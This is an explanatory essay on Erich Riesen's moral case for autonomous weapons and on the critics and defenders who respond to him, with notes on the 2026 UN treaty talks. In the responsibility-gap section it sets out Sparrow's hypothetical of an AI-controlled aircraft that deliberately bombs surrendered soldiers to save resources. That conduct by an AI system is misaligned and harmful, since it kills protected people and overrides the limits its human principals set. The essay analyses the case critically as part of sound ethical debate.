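# Erich Riesen's Moral Case for Autonomous Weapons

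## Autonomous weapons, the dispute over a ban, and what Riesen claims

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. Armed forces already own a few. Diplomats, campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than a decade over whether states should prohibit them, and Simpson and Müller noted in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) that most writers opposed their use. By contrast, the philosopher Erich Riesen argues in "The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems" (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2022) that states have strong moral reasons to develop such weapons and, if the weapons can reliably comply with the laws of war, to use them. Some of these reasons concern war's effects on a state's own soldiers, and the rest its effects on enemies and civilians. Riesen also wrote a short version, "The Moral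 Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems", for the blog of the American Philosophical Association.

### Levels of autonomy

Military writers describe an engagement as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. A force detects something, works out what it is, chooses whether to attack it, and attacks. Riesen sorts weapons by which steps a person still performs. With much modern equipment, machines observe, orient and act, while a person decides whom to target. One example is the remotely piloted drone, an uncrewed aircraft whose human operator chooses its targets and so is "in the loop".

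A supervised autonomous weapon completes all four steps while a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it. Riesen's example is the US Navy's Aegis Combat System when its crew switches it to Auto-Special mode. A fully autonomous weapon doesn't need anyone to watch it and can work without a communications link to its operator. Riesen's example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition with at least one fully autonomous setting. It searches a limited area for enemy radars and attacks what it finds. Riesen points out that Harpy targets radars and not people. Full autonomy therefore already exists, but in a task that doesn't require distinguishing combatants from civilians.

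"Autonomy" here means only that the machine performs certain tasks with little or no direct human intervention. Riesen denies that the weapons of the near future will have moral autonomy, the capacity to choose the principles and goals one lives by. In his view, they can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes, and responsibility belongs to the whole system of designers, testers, commanders and hardware. He therefore dislikes the phrase "killer robots", which leads people to ask whether a machine could ever have a soldier's moral judgment. He asks instead whether hardware and software can reliably carry out judgments that people have made ahead of time, such as what counts as surrender, and he thinks only testing can settle that.

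### The rules of war

Just war theory is the tradition of moral thought about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. They apply whether or not a side's cause is just.

The rule of distinction allows a force to target combatants and military objects but not civilians. It also protects combatants who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The rule is hard to apply where fighters dress like civilians.

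When an attack on a legitimate target will also hurt civilians, proportionality requires that the expected civilian harm not be excessive relative to the military gain. Somebody has to judge this because the two quantities have no common unit. Human Rights Watch (2016) stresses that commanders make this judgment in planning and also during operations, whenever they must decide whether to continue an attack or call it off.

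Necessity is the principle that force may not exceed what a legitimate military aim requires. In a 2022 abstract on PhilArchive, Blanchard and Taddeo argue that it requires minimal force, and they criticize the literature on autonomous weapons for overlooking it. The principle matters for Riesen because he argues in the second half of his case that machines could often achieve a military aim without killing.

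### The dispute over a ban

The call for a ban reached a wide public in 2015 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-governmental organisation. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz treats the letter as a turning point in public attention. Human Rights Watch wants a ban before the weapons come into use, and much of its case concerns the rules just described. It argues that combatants on contemporary battlefields often hide who they are, that recognising them takes human judgment, and that it is "not credible to assume a solution will be found" to the problem of replicating that judgment in a machine. It expects proportionality to be harder still. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell bases her case for a ban on a different claim, that law and ethics require a human being to make the decision to kill close to the moment of killing. Her objection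 would remain even if better software resolved Human Rights Watch's worry about distinction.

The best-known optimist is the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2010 that autonomous systems could come to fight more justly than human soldiers do. Riesen adopts his point that a robot can act conservatively, since losing it costs only money, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first to stay alive. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, also recommended against a ban, but he wanted special standards of reliability for the weapons and legal rules for allocating responsibility for what they do. Earlier defenders had argued from good consequences, but Simpson and Müller later argued from within just war theory, which does not simply add up harms and benefits across people. They thought the crucial question was whether the technology redistributes risk fairly. Riesen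 is closer to them than to Arkin because he is interested in who bears the burdens of war.

Diplomats have failed to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons. They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The committee chair, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, had drafted a mandate that gave negotiators fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 to complete a draft protocol. A group of seven countries wanted twenty-five days and a draft within 2027.

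The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference ended just before five in the morning on 21 November. An overwhelming majority of states wanted a mandate leading to a binding treaty, but an all-night session could not overcome Russia's objections, according to the Guardian's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The parties settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Ziegler (2026) sums up the result in his title, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Talks will continue, but the parties have not committed to a ban or to any binding rules.

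### What Riesen claims

Riesen earned his doctorate at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2022 and later became a postdoctoral researcher in the ethics of technology at Texas A&M University, according to Texas A&M's *Erich Riesen* page. He first presented the argument in January 2021, at the American Philosophical Association's Eastern Division conference. Riesen's *Curriculum Vitae* lists three more talks that year under the title "Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Principle of Unnecessary Risk". The summary appeared in February 2022 and the article later that year, and a chapter of his dissertation covers the same material. In July 2023 he gave a follow-up talk, "The Moral Case Revisited: Why Lethal Autonomy Is Still a Good Idea", at a military ethics conference.

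In the article's abstract on PhilPeople, Riesen asserts "two strong, prima facie obligations". A prima facie obligation is a real moral reason to act that stronger reasons can outweigh. Someone who has promised to meet a friend still has such an obligation when she stops to help an injured stranger, but the stranger's need counts for more. Riesen says little about the reasons that might outweigh his two obligations.

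Riesen also limits his claim in other ways, which the Blog of the APA summary lists. He considers only the use of autonomous weapons in just wars, and he sets aside arms races, economic cost and relative military strength. His reasons for using the weapons apply only to those he calls technologically sophisticated, which follow the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled system, such as a drone. He leaves open whether engineers can build them. He says he is not defending the use of autonomous weapons as the right choice all things considered. He argues that they should not be banned, "at least not now", and recommends more research and development.

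One sentence of the summary seems to go much further. Riesen writes that a state and its agents "are obligated to deploy technologically sophisticated AWS" (autonomous weapon systems). The phrase "technologically sophisticated" includes the condition that the weapons comply with the law, so the sentence concerns weapons that may not exist yet. Two sentences later he restates the point in weaker terms, writing that if we created weapons that reliably follow the laws of war, "we would have strong moral reasons to use them". The obligation to deploy is best read as prima facie, like the rest, rather than as a final verdict. A government could accept it in full and still rightly refuse to deploy the weapons if, for example, they endangered nuclear stability.

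It is less clear how Riesen gets from strong reasons to rejecting a ban. Opposing a ban is a practical conclusion that would normally require weighing the objections, but he says he will not respond to all of them. He answers a few and offers a "hunch" that many others fail too. The better support for his position is that a ban now would rule out moral gains that research might show to be possible, while research commits nobody to deployment. Supporters of a ban can reply that weapons programmes gain momentum and that rivals respond with programmes of their own. Riesen has set arms races aside, so he has no reply to that within this argument.

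Riesen's opposition to a ban also leaves room for substantial regulation. In the summary, he imagines an international body that sets a tolerance level, a maximum share of civilian deaths for a given type of attack, and he would blame that body if it set the level too high. His scheme needs standards of this sort, which a treaty could set without banning the weapons.

### Parity with humans, and what it would take to show it

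Arkin's argument depends on a prediction that machines will fight better than people, but Riesen's argument from soldiers' risk does not. Suppose that drones under human control and a new autonomous weapon would wrongly kill the same number of civilians over a thousand strikes. Arkin's reason for preferring the autonomous weapon would no longer apply, but Riesen's would, because fewer people would have to make decisions to kill and live with them afterwards. Riesen is extending Bradley Strawser's principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. He also expects autonomous weapons to benefit enemies and civilians through less collateral damage and fewer deaths, and that part of his case does require machines to do better than people in some respects.

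Even parity is hard to define. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article that defends such weapons against one common objection, faults critics for treating reliability as a simple measure, when it depends on the setting and the user. This is also a problem for Riesen's "average performance", because a weapon that equals a drone crew over open desert but does far worse in a town will pass or fail depending on the mix of missions in the average. Riesen partly answers this by assuming that operators deploy a weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. But then the fair comparison is with human-controlled systems in those conditions, and armed forces would have to establish parity separately for each setting.

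Zając (2024) thinks the debate over autonomous weapons is deadlocked, and that it makes sense to assign a burden of proof because the debate concerns law and safety and will end in a practical decision. He places the burden of proof on compliance with the laws of war on the weapons' defenders. This burden is heavy for any particular weapon, because its makers must test it in conditions that realistically replicate its intended use. Zając suspects that many designs, especially those built with machine learning, will fail.

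He thinks one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply. He offers an uncrewed fighter that attacks only aircraft inside a zone closed to civilian traffic. Everyone in an enemy aircraft there is a combatant, and at long range a modern fighter crew has no way to surrender except by bailing out. The example succeeds against the universal claim, but it shows little about whether a weapon could comply in the crowded streets that Human Rights Watch has in mind. Zając concedes that defenders of autonomous weapons have yet to prove compliance in the harder environments.

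On everything else, Zając puts the burden of proof on those who want a ban. He argues that governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and that giving up a potentially transformative weapon would require Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to accept serious danger. The reasons for a ban must appeal to values as widely shared as national defence, and must be ones that could also apply to other classes of weapon. He finds that no current objection meets this standard. He takes the fear for nuclear stability most seriously, but answers that only some autonomous weapons threaten nuclear forces, so a narrower rule might be enough. He rejects objections based on the dignity of enemy combatants because, in his view, an attacker who obeys the laws of war already shows them all the respect that combat allows.

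Like Zając, Riesen says that nobody can settle by reasoning alone whether a machine can comply, and he describes his two sets of reasons as a "high moral hill" that advocates of a ban must overcome. Zając's case rests mostly on military advantage, which he assumes would be at least as great as the advantage that drones brought, and which a threatened state may not lightly refuse. Riesen sets aside relative military strength, so his case has to rest entirely on the harm that people would otherwise suffer or do in war. Its strength depends on how large that harm is and how well autonomous weapons can prevent it.

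## The argument from risk to a state's own soldiers

Riesen takes his first argument from the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who defended drones in "Moral Predators", a 2010 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk (quoted in full in Olsthoorn's *Killing from a Safe Distance*, 2022) holds that someone who orders another person to accomplish a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse or expose that person to potentially lethal risk. Strawser allows such risk only when it helps to accomplish the goal in a way that no safer means could.

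A drone can often do the work of a crewed aircraft without putting a pilot in the air. Strawser concludes that a military has a duty to use a drone for a just action whenever it can do so without losing significant capability. He doesn't think drones raise a new kind of moral problem, and describes them as continuing "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe" (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014).

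Some writers object to killing without risk. Paul Kahn, whom Simpson and Müller cite, holds that combatants may injure each other only while both sides are in danger. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, wants soldiers to accept some danger to spare civilians. Olsthoorn points out that sharing danger and sparing civilians can conflict. A drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and send back detailed images, so an air force that insists on sharing the danger may leave civilians worse off. Strawser's principle also forbids a commander to violate justice to protect her soldiers, so she may not make them safer by unjustly shifting the danger onto civilians.

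Strawser foresaw that somebody might use his principle to argue for autonomous weapons. He rejected that argument because he thought that stronger reasons can override the principle, and that the objections to autonomous weapons are strong enough to do so. Riesen himself raises a further doubt, which is that a drone pilot in a Nevada bunker is already about as safe as anyone fighting a war can be. If only lethal risk counts, autonomous weapons would barely make her safer. They could save soldiers who now fight on foot or in tanks, but remotely controlled machines could save many of those soldiers too.

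### Riesen's extension

Riesen replies that Strawser counts too few kinds of risk. Soldiers also suffer depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and guilt. Olsthoorn likewise notes that drone crews may develop PTSD and moral injury, and concludes that in this sense drone warfare is not riskless at all. Soldiers also run what Riesen calls moral risk, the risk of becoming culpable for a wrong. His extended principle of unnecessary risk covers all three kinds. The argument in the Blog of the APA summary comes to this:

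1. In a just war, a state should not make its own soldiers run moral, psychological or lethal risks that it could avoid.
2. If a technology would reduce such risk while remaining as effective as the alternatives, the state ought to use it.
3. Technologically sophisticated autonomous weapons would be as effective as human-controlled systems.
4. Deploying them would reduce soldiers' moral, psychological and lethal risk.
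5. No other feasible means lowers these risks as far.
6. Therefore a state that has such weapons has a prima facie obligation to deploy them.

Riesen adds a principle for weapons that don't exist yet. If a technology might seriously reduce these risks, the state has strong reasons to spend some time and money developing it. This principle is easier to defend than the obligation to deploy, because it requires only a reasonable chance that the weapons would work as he hopes.

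It would take studies of soldiers and drone crews to show whether fewer decisions to kill would mean less psychological harm. The moral part of the argument is more unusual, but others share Riesen's concern about moral risk. In *Outsourcing Duty*, Robillard and Strawser (2022) ask whether America's professional soldiers have carried too much of the moral weight of the country's wars since it adopted an all-volunteer force. They use the term "moral exploitation" for the wrong of placing such burdens on people. In *Filling the Ranks*, Parry and Easton bring moral risk into the ethics of military recruitment. Since Strawser co-wrote *Outsourcing Duty*, his followers would find it hard to insist that only lethal risk matters. But a state that accepted the complaint about moral exploitation could respond without autonomous weapons, for instance by recruiting differently or fighting fewer wars.

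### The panel case

To show that moral risk matters on its own, Riesen imagines the United States considering a drone strike in a just war. Three high-level terrorists are in a house with three civilians. No ground attack is possible, the military will lose track of the terrorists if they leave, and there is no reason to think they are an active threat to the country. The decision is made either by one senior commander or by a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four senior commanders, who hear the case and decide by simple majority in a secret vote.

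Riesen stipulates that the commander and the panel are equally likely to decide correctly. If either would have ordered the strike, and ethicists mostly agree that it was disproportionate given what the deciders knew, then whoever decided is culpable. Neither procedure puts any soldier's life at risk, so Strawser's original principle gives no reason to choose between them. Riesen thinks the panel is still better because it spreads the culpability.

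One objection is that the total culpability is the same whether one person bears it or many share it. Riesen answers by comparing culpability to pain. One person feeling a hundred units of pain is worse than a hundred people feeling one unit each, because pain becomes disproportionately worse as it intensifies. He proposes that the badness of culpability likewise rises faster than its amount for any one person, but only linearly with the number of people who share it.

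Riesen gives no formula, but an example shows what the proposal requires. Suppose the wrongful strike carries 11 units of culpability, and the badness for each person is the square of their units of culpability.

| Who bears the culpability | Units per person | Total badness |
|---|---|---|
| The commander alone | 11 | 121 |
| Eleven panellists, in equal shares | 1 | 11 |
| Only the six who voted for the strike, in equal shares | about 1.8 | about 20 |
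| Eleven panellists, each bearing the full amount | 11 | 1,331 |

The panel does much better than the commander if its members divide the culpability, and much worse if each of them bears all of it. Without the rising curve, dividing 11 units among 11 people would gain nothing, since the total would still be 11. Riesen therefore needs both the curve and the division. On these numbers, even an imperfect division favours the panel of eleven, as long as each member bears less than about 30 per cent of what the commander would have borne.

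In the summary, Riesen argues for the curve but assumes that guilt is divided among the people who share a decision. Yet two people who plan a murder together don't seem half as guilty as one who plans it alone. On the panel, each member's guilt may depend heavily on the vote count. If the panel approves a strike by six votes to five, each member of the majority could have prevented it by voting the other way, and it is hard to see why the other five votes in favor should reduce her guilt. If the vote is unanimous, no member could have prevented the strike alone, so it is more plausible that each bears a reduced share.

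The comparison with pain also has a weakness. Pain is bad because of how it feels, but a person can be culpable and feel nothing. If culpability is bad because it leads to guilt and distress, then moral risk is mostly psychological risk, and only evidence about guilt can establish the curve. If culpability is bad in itself, we can't infer from facts about pain how quickly its badness rises.

### From the panel to the weapon

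Riesen thinks the panel is like an autonomous weapon in many ways. When such a weapon wrongly kills a civilian in the conditions its makers designed it for, many people at the company share the blame.

But the panel in his example is deciding on an ordinary drone strike. If eleven people can share culpability for a strike with a human pilot, a state can reduce moral risk without building a new weapon. That casts doubt on the premise that no other feasible means lowers the risks as far. Riesen could reply that a panel cannot meet during a firefight, and that it neither protects infantry nor spares a drone crew from carrying out the strike. These replies are good for much of war but weaker for planned drone strikes, because the crew already faces almost no risk of death. For such strikes, a state could combine panels with psychological care and shorter tours of duty, and Riesen would have to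 show that autonomous weapons do better than this combination.

The panel also differs from a weapons company. Its members all consider the same house and the same three civilians, while an engineer never considers the particular strike and is culpable only if she did her own job badly. Her mistake may also affect many strikes. Suppose that a hundred pilots each become culpable for one wrongful killing, worth one unit of culpability. Squaring each pilot's share as before gives a total badness of 100. Now suppose that a single design flaw causes a hundred wrongful killings by autonomous weapons, and that twenty engineers share the hundred units equally. Each bears five, so the total badness is 20 times 25, or 500. Squaring made the total lower for the panel than for the commander, but here it makes the total higher for the engineers than for the pilots. Riesen can avoid this result if more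 than a hundred people share the blame, or if the engineers are culpable once for their carelessness however many people die. Whether either condition holds depends on the weapon and on one's theory of blame.

In the comments under the Blog of the APA summary, one reader suggested that whole political communities bear responsibility for war, in which case employing fewer decision-makers would not reduce the blame. Riesen replied that a group can cause an event or be legally liable for it, but only individual people can be culpable. We can punish a company, he said, only because it consists of people who can suffer. He added that groups already operate drones. Drone crews must then share culpability too, so the question becomes whether a weapons programme spreads it among more people than a drone crew does. Riesen calls this largely an empirical matter.

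Another commenter mentioned people who worked on the Manhattan Project and later felt guilty, which suggests that autonomous weapons may only shift distress from soldiers to engineers. Riesen answered that each engineer would bear a smaller share, and that he would expect psychological harm to decrease with distance from an unjustified killing. But in the same reply he said that drone pilots can develop PTSD at rates as high as troops on the ground, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that harm simply decreases with distance.

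He added that even just shifting responsibility from 18-year-olds to commanding officers, defence contractors and international bodies would be an improvement. This claim about fairness could be true even if the curve were wrong. But commanding officers are soldiers too, so shifting culpability from a private to a general keeps it within the group that the extended principle is supposed to protect.

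Riesen thinks the shift would also require a change in the law for contractors, who, as he understands it, are currently immune from liability when their technology goes wrong. Until the law changed, the people who built a defective weapon could be morally to blame while their company owed the weapon's victims nothing.

### The responsibility gap

Riesen can move blame from one person to another only if somebody is to blame. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that nobody would be to blame for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon did. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge.

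Sparrow considers who could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The programmers may have warned buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control everything it does. The commanding officer accepts a risk when she sends it into action, as she does when she fires artillery. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold her responsible for the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, and if it could, sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer be a moral gain. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be held responsible for what they do.

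Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. Blaming the officer anyway would risk "a grave injustice to our own military personnel". This is awkward for Riesen, whose principle is meant to protect them. An unfairly blamed officer is not culpable, so her moral risk in Riesen's sense does not increase, but her psychological risk may well increase.

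Riesen denies that there is a gap. He and Sparrow disagree partly because they are discussing different machines. Sparrow had in mind systems with something like beliefs, desires and values that they could revise themselves, and he accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were morally similar to other long-range weapons. Riesen defends weapons that get their goals from people.

Simpson and Müller deny that there is a responsibility gap even for Sparrow's more advanced machines, and they draw on his own comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony and his lieutenants in the Lord's Resistance Army are responsible for killings by the children they abducted, because they gave weapons to people who were not competent to use them. By the same reasoning, responsibility for a robot's unjust killings would usually extend to senior officers and politicians. This fits Riesen's claim that blame moves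 up the chain of command.

For less autonomous weapons, Simpson and Müller use tolerance levels to assign blame, as Riesen does. They adapt the term from engineering to mean how reliable a system ought to be, given its value, its cost and who would suffer if it failed. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible, but if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. Commanders, weapons engineers and regulators would have similar duties, and blame would fall on whoever neglected theirs. Sometimes this would be a regulator or a company, as Riesen hopes. Riesen agrees that a commander who used the weapon outside its limits would still be responsible for the deaths.

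A bridge may also collapse in a flood that engineers expect once in 300 years. If building for such a flood would have wasted resources, nobody is at fault for the deaths. Simpson and Müller accept the same result in war. A morally adequate standard might allow a weapon to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants, and nobody would be blameworthy for those civilian deaths. Somebody might still owe compensation, as a drug company may for a rare side effect of a useful medicine. So somebody could still be responsible in a broad sense, but nobody would be culpable, and culpability is what Riesen wants to spread.

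If nobody is culpable for a harm that an autonomous weapon causes, Riesen could welcome that, since no soldier would bear the culpability. But a careful drone pilot who makes an excusable mistake is not culpable either, so autonomous weapons would reduce moral risk only where a human would have been at fault. Riesen has to count the distress of a pilot who killed a civilian through no fault of her own as psychological risk.

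Simpson and Müller also demand more of the weapons than Riesen does. Their test is whether risk is distributed fairly, which they illustrate with a population of 20 million in which each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. One policy would cut the expected deaths to 11, but it would sacrifice the safety of a million people for the sake of the others by raising their risk to 1 in 100,000. Another would benefit everyone, though unequally, by eliminating the risk for half the population and halving it for the rest, leaving 10 expected deaths.

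They think autonomous weapons could resemble the better policy by keeping one side's soldiers out of danger while making the other side's civilians safer than they would be against an all-human force. They therefore require the risk to those civilians to be lower than with human soldiers, and as low as is technologically feasible. A weapon that only equalled the average drone could meet Riesen's standard but fail theirs if engineers could have made it safer.

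Wood (2024) has a simpler answer to the responsibility gap. He argues that in almost all cases, one or more people will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. This removes Sparrow's worry but creates a problem for Riesen, because if responsibility lies with whoever deploys the weapon, much of it stays within the armed forces. The gain for soldiers then depends on how many of them decide on deployment and how senior they are.

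### Accepting responsibility in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose to close the gap by having people volunteer for responsibility. As Chomanski (2023) explains in *A Moral Bind?*, they accept that nobody can predict everything an autonomous weapon will do. Those who design, develop and deploy it must therefore agree beforehand, as individuals and not as representatives of an organisation, to answer for its unforeseen effects as well as the intended ones. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit" and permit it only for non-lethal weapons.

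If they are right, Riesen's argument faces two problems. The restriction rules out the lethal weapons he defends, and an officer who agrees to answer for whatever happens takes on more moral risk than one who answers only for her own mistakes. Unless the volunteers divide this responsibility among themselves, they resemble the panel whose members each bear the full 11 units.

Chomanski doubts that armed forces would hold the volunteers to their word. He cites an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 that killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, two other adults and seven children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake, but two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved. He also cites a 2014 report in which Amnesty International criticised American military justice for relying on soldiers' own accounts and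 letting commanders block prosecutions.

He also worries that accountability, if it did work, would make people too cautious. His example is a team at the US Food and Drug Administration that was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Similarly, an officer who expected blame for using an autonomous weapon, but none for leaving it in storage, might not use it even when it could save lives.

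People can be culpable without being punished, so Chomanski's evidence does not refute Riesen's claim that culpability would move up the chain of command. It does cast doubt on Riesen's hope that feelings of guilt would move up too, since an official whom nobody investigates may feel very little guilt. The Kabul strike also complicates his picture of the present, because people controlled that strike and the military punished none of them, junior or senior.

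Riesen grants that dividing responsibility among too many people might make drone pilots less careful and so lead to more unjust killings, but says it will not affect how an autonomous weapon behaves. He is right about the machine, but people still decide how thoroughly to test it, where to send it and when to withdraw it. Chomanski expects lenient accountability to make them use such weapons too often. If each of them feels only a small share of the blame, each has less reason to be careful, and more civilians may die.

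## The argument from harm to enemies and civilians

Riesen's other argument concerns the people whom an army attacks or endangers. He reads just war theory as requiring an army to use nonlethal weapons whenever these can achieve its aims without unnecessary risk to its own soldiers. Soldiers can seldom meet that condition, because one who walks up to an armed enemy to take away his rifle will probably die. Riesen thinks machines could meet it far more often. The argument in the Blog of the APA summary comes to this:

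1. A military ought to use nonlethal means when these achieve its aim without unnecessary risk to its soldiers.
2. Human forces can rarely use such means without putting themselves in great danger.
3. A machine has no welfare or inherent value, so losing one has no direct moral cost.
4. A military can therefore send machines to take the risks that nonlethal methods involve.
5. Therefore a military with suitable machines could, and should, spare many people whom its soldiers would have killed.

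Even a lethal machine can hold its fire for longer than a soldier, so Riesen thinks we could reasonably require less collateral damage and more certainty that the target is a combatant.

Riesen takes as his model John Canning's proposal that machines target weapons instead of people. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood quotes Canning describing his "dream machine", which would take the rifle out of a soldier's hands, saw it in half, give back the pieces and wish him a nice day. Riesen expects such machines to greatly benefit civilians who keep guns to protect themselves. A frightened soldier may mistake them for fighters and shoot them, but Canning's machine would only destroy their guns.

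Aiming at weapons instead of people doesn't always spare people, though. A machine might take a rifle from a soldier, but a missile aimed at a tank also kills the crew. Losing a machine can also lead to deaths indirectly. If a robot clearing a street ahead of an infantry platoon lets the enemy fire first, the soldiers behind it may die. A ship's missile defences have to fire at incoming missiles immediately.

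### What autonomy adds

Riesen admits that this argument supports remotely piloted drones just as much as autonomous weapons. A drone's operator is in no physical danger either, so she too can wait for a clearer view or try to disarm someone. To favor autonomous weapons over drones, Riesen has to add his argument about the psychological and moral risks to soldiers. Leaving other objections aside, he uses both arguments to rank lethal autonomous weapons above lethal drones, and nonlethal autonomous weapons above nonlethal drones.

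Riesen doesn't compare a nonlethal drone with a lethal autonomous weapon, a case in which his two arguments conflict. The drone would be better for enemies and civilians, while the autonomous weapon might spare the drone's operator some distress. But disarming people is presumably much less distressing than killing them, and it is hard to believe that the remaining distress could justify killing someone the operator could have disarmed. Riesen could accept this and say that a nonlethal autonomous weapon would be better still, but he would then be defending a different weapon from the one the campaign for a ban is mostly about.

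### If machines can spare lives, why let them kill?

Wood thinks the usual case for autonomous weapons is also a case against making them lethal. He wrote in 2020, before Riesen's article, and had Arkin and other optimists in mind, but Riesen shares several of his premises. Suppose a robot aims better than any soldier, processes information faster and can move closer without risking anyone's life. An army wins by causing casualties, and in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, whether dead or wounded. A robot that can reliably shoot soldiers in the leg can therefore cause the casualties an army needs without aiming to kill. Since needless killing is wrong, Wood concludes that designing the robot to kill would be wrong too. He reasons similarly that a state must try to arrest insurgents if it regards them as criminals, and must not kill them needlessly if it regards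 them as ordinary combatants.

Wood also thinks lethal autonomous weapons would probably be illegal. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" and obliges states to check whether any new weapon would break the law. Wood grants that soldiers may aim to kill, but he applies the rules for equipment to autonomous weapons. This step is open to question, because a sniper's rifle is legal although snipers aim to kill. Wood has to treat the choice of where to aim as part of a weapon's design once software makes that choice. A government could reply that it is still a tactic, which a commander has just chosen earlier.

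The rules on tactics are more permissive. Heller notes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the laws of war allow an attack on a uniformed combatant anywhere, at any time and with any amount of force. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the principles of humanity and necessity create a duty to use the least harmful means, but key states and commentators largely rejected this argument, as Shany and Shereshevsky report in *Programmed to Obey* (2025). Riesen's first premise is therefore easier to defend as a moral claim than as a legal one.

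When killing is necessary, Wood would have the robot ask a human overseer for permission. This is awkward for Riesen, because it gives soldiers back the decisions he most wants to take from them. Wood also lets the overseer grant a blanket permission when a threat first appears, so the robot doesn't have to ask before each shot. But if a commander could grant that permission at launch, the result would be hard to distinguish from the weapon Wood objects to.

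A more moderate view is that the robot should use as little force as possible, which will occasionally mean killing. Blanchard and Taddeo read necessity as a demand for minimal force, which suggests this view. Wood finds the moderate view easier to defend in theory but very hard to apply, because working out the least harmful effective option takes moral judgment that machines lack. He prefers a fixed rule against aiming to kill, and accepts that civilians or friendly soldiers might sometimes die as a result. He has no direct answer to the objection that nonlethal machines would fight less well. He agrees that if they would, necessity doesn't rule out lethal machines, but he insists that states demonstrate their advantage before deploying them.

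How much this affects Riesen's case depends on how capable the machines are. His "technologically sophisticated" weapon has to follow the laws of war only as well as a drone crew does, and it could do that without being able to disarm anyone. For such a weapon, killing may be necessary, in which case Wood's objection fails, but so does Riesen's hope of sparing enemy soldiers. More capable machines would make that hope more realistic, but they would also make it harder to justify having them kill. Riesen's second argument supports lethal weapons mainly insofar as they are more careful about whom they kill.

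Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, describes a case of this kind. An enemy headquarters in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside, and the target is important enough that an attack could lawfully kill up to twenty civilians. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed autonomous drone recognises uniforms very reliably but may mistake a mop for a rifle, so the attacker expects it to kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians. Wood argues that using the drone would not violate distinction, because the attacker is directing it at a military target, as she would the bomb. She would have to choose the drone, unless she needed it for another mission, because it would kill fewer civilians.

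This is a good case for a lethal autonomous weapon over a bomb. A person flying the same drone could tell a mop from a rifle, so the autonomous version would be preferable only if, say, the enemy had jammed the radio link. Wood's 2020 reasoning implies that the attacker should also ask whether the drone needs to kill the soldiers.

Riesen's premises therefore support lethal autonomous weapons only for tasks that nonlethal means cannot accomplish, such as shooting down a crewed bomber. A treaty that banned lethal autonomous weapons but permitted nonlethal ones would still allow most of the benefits described in his second argument. Wood opposes a blanket ban on autonomous weapons and wants research to continue.

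### Is it enough to match human soldiers?

Riesen illustrates his standard of average human compliance with the rules of distinction, surrender and proportionality. He doesn't mention necessity, although the nonlethality argument depends on something very like it. A weapon that never attacked a civilian or a surrendering soldier, but killed hundreds of enemies it could have disabled, would do well by his three examples but badly by Blanchard and Taddeo's principle.

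Autonomous weapons could also match the human rate of wrongful strikes while increasing the total number. Suppose that 5 per cent of strikes are wrongful, whether people or machines choose the targets. A force that carries out 1,000 strikes carries out 50 wrongful ones. If autonomous weapons allow it to carry out 3,000, 150 will be wrongful, yet by Riesen's standard nothing has got worse. To keep the total at 50, the rate would have to fall to about 1.7 per cent. A government that looks only at the rate will miss this increase. The extra strikes could still be justified, because they might shorten a just war and save lives.

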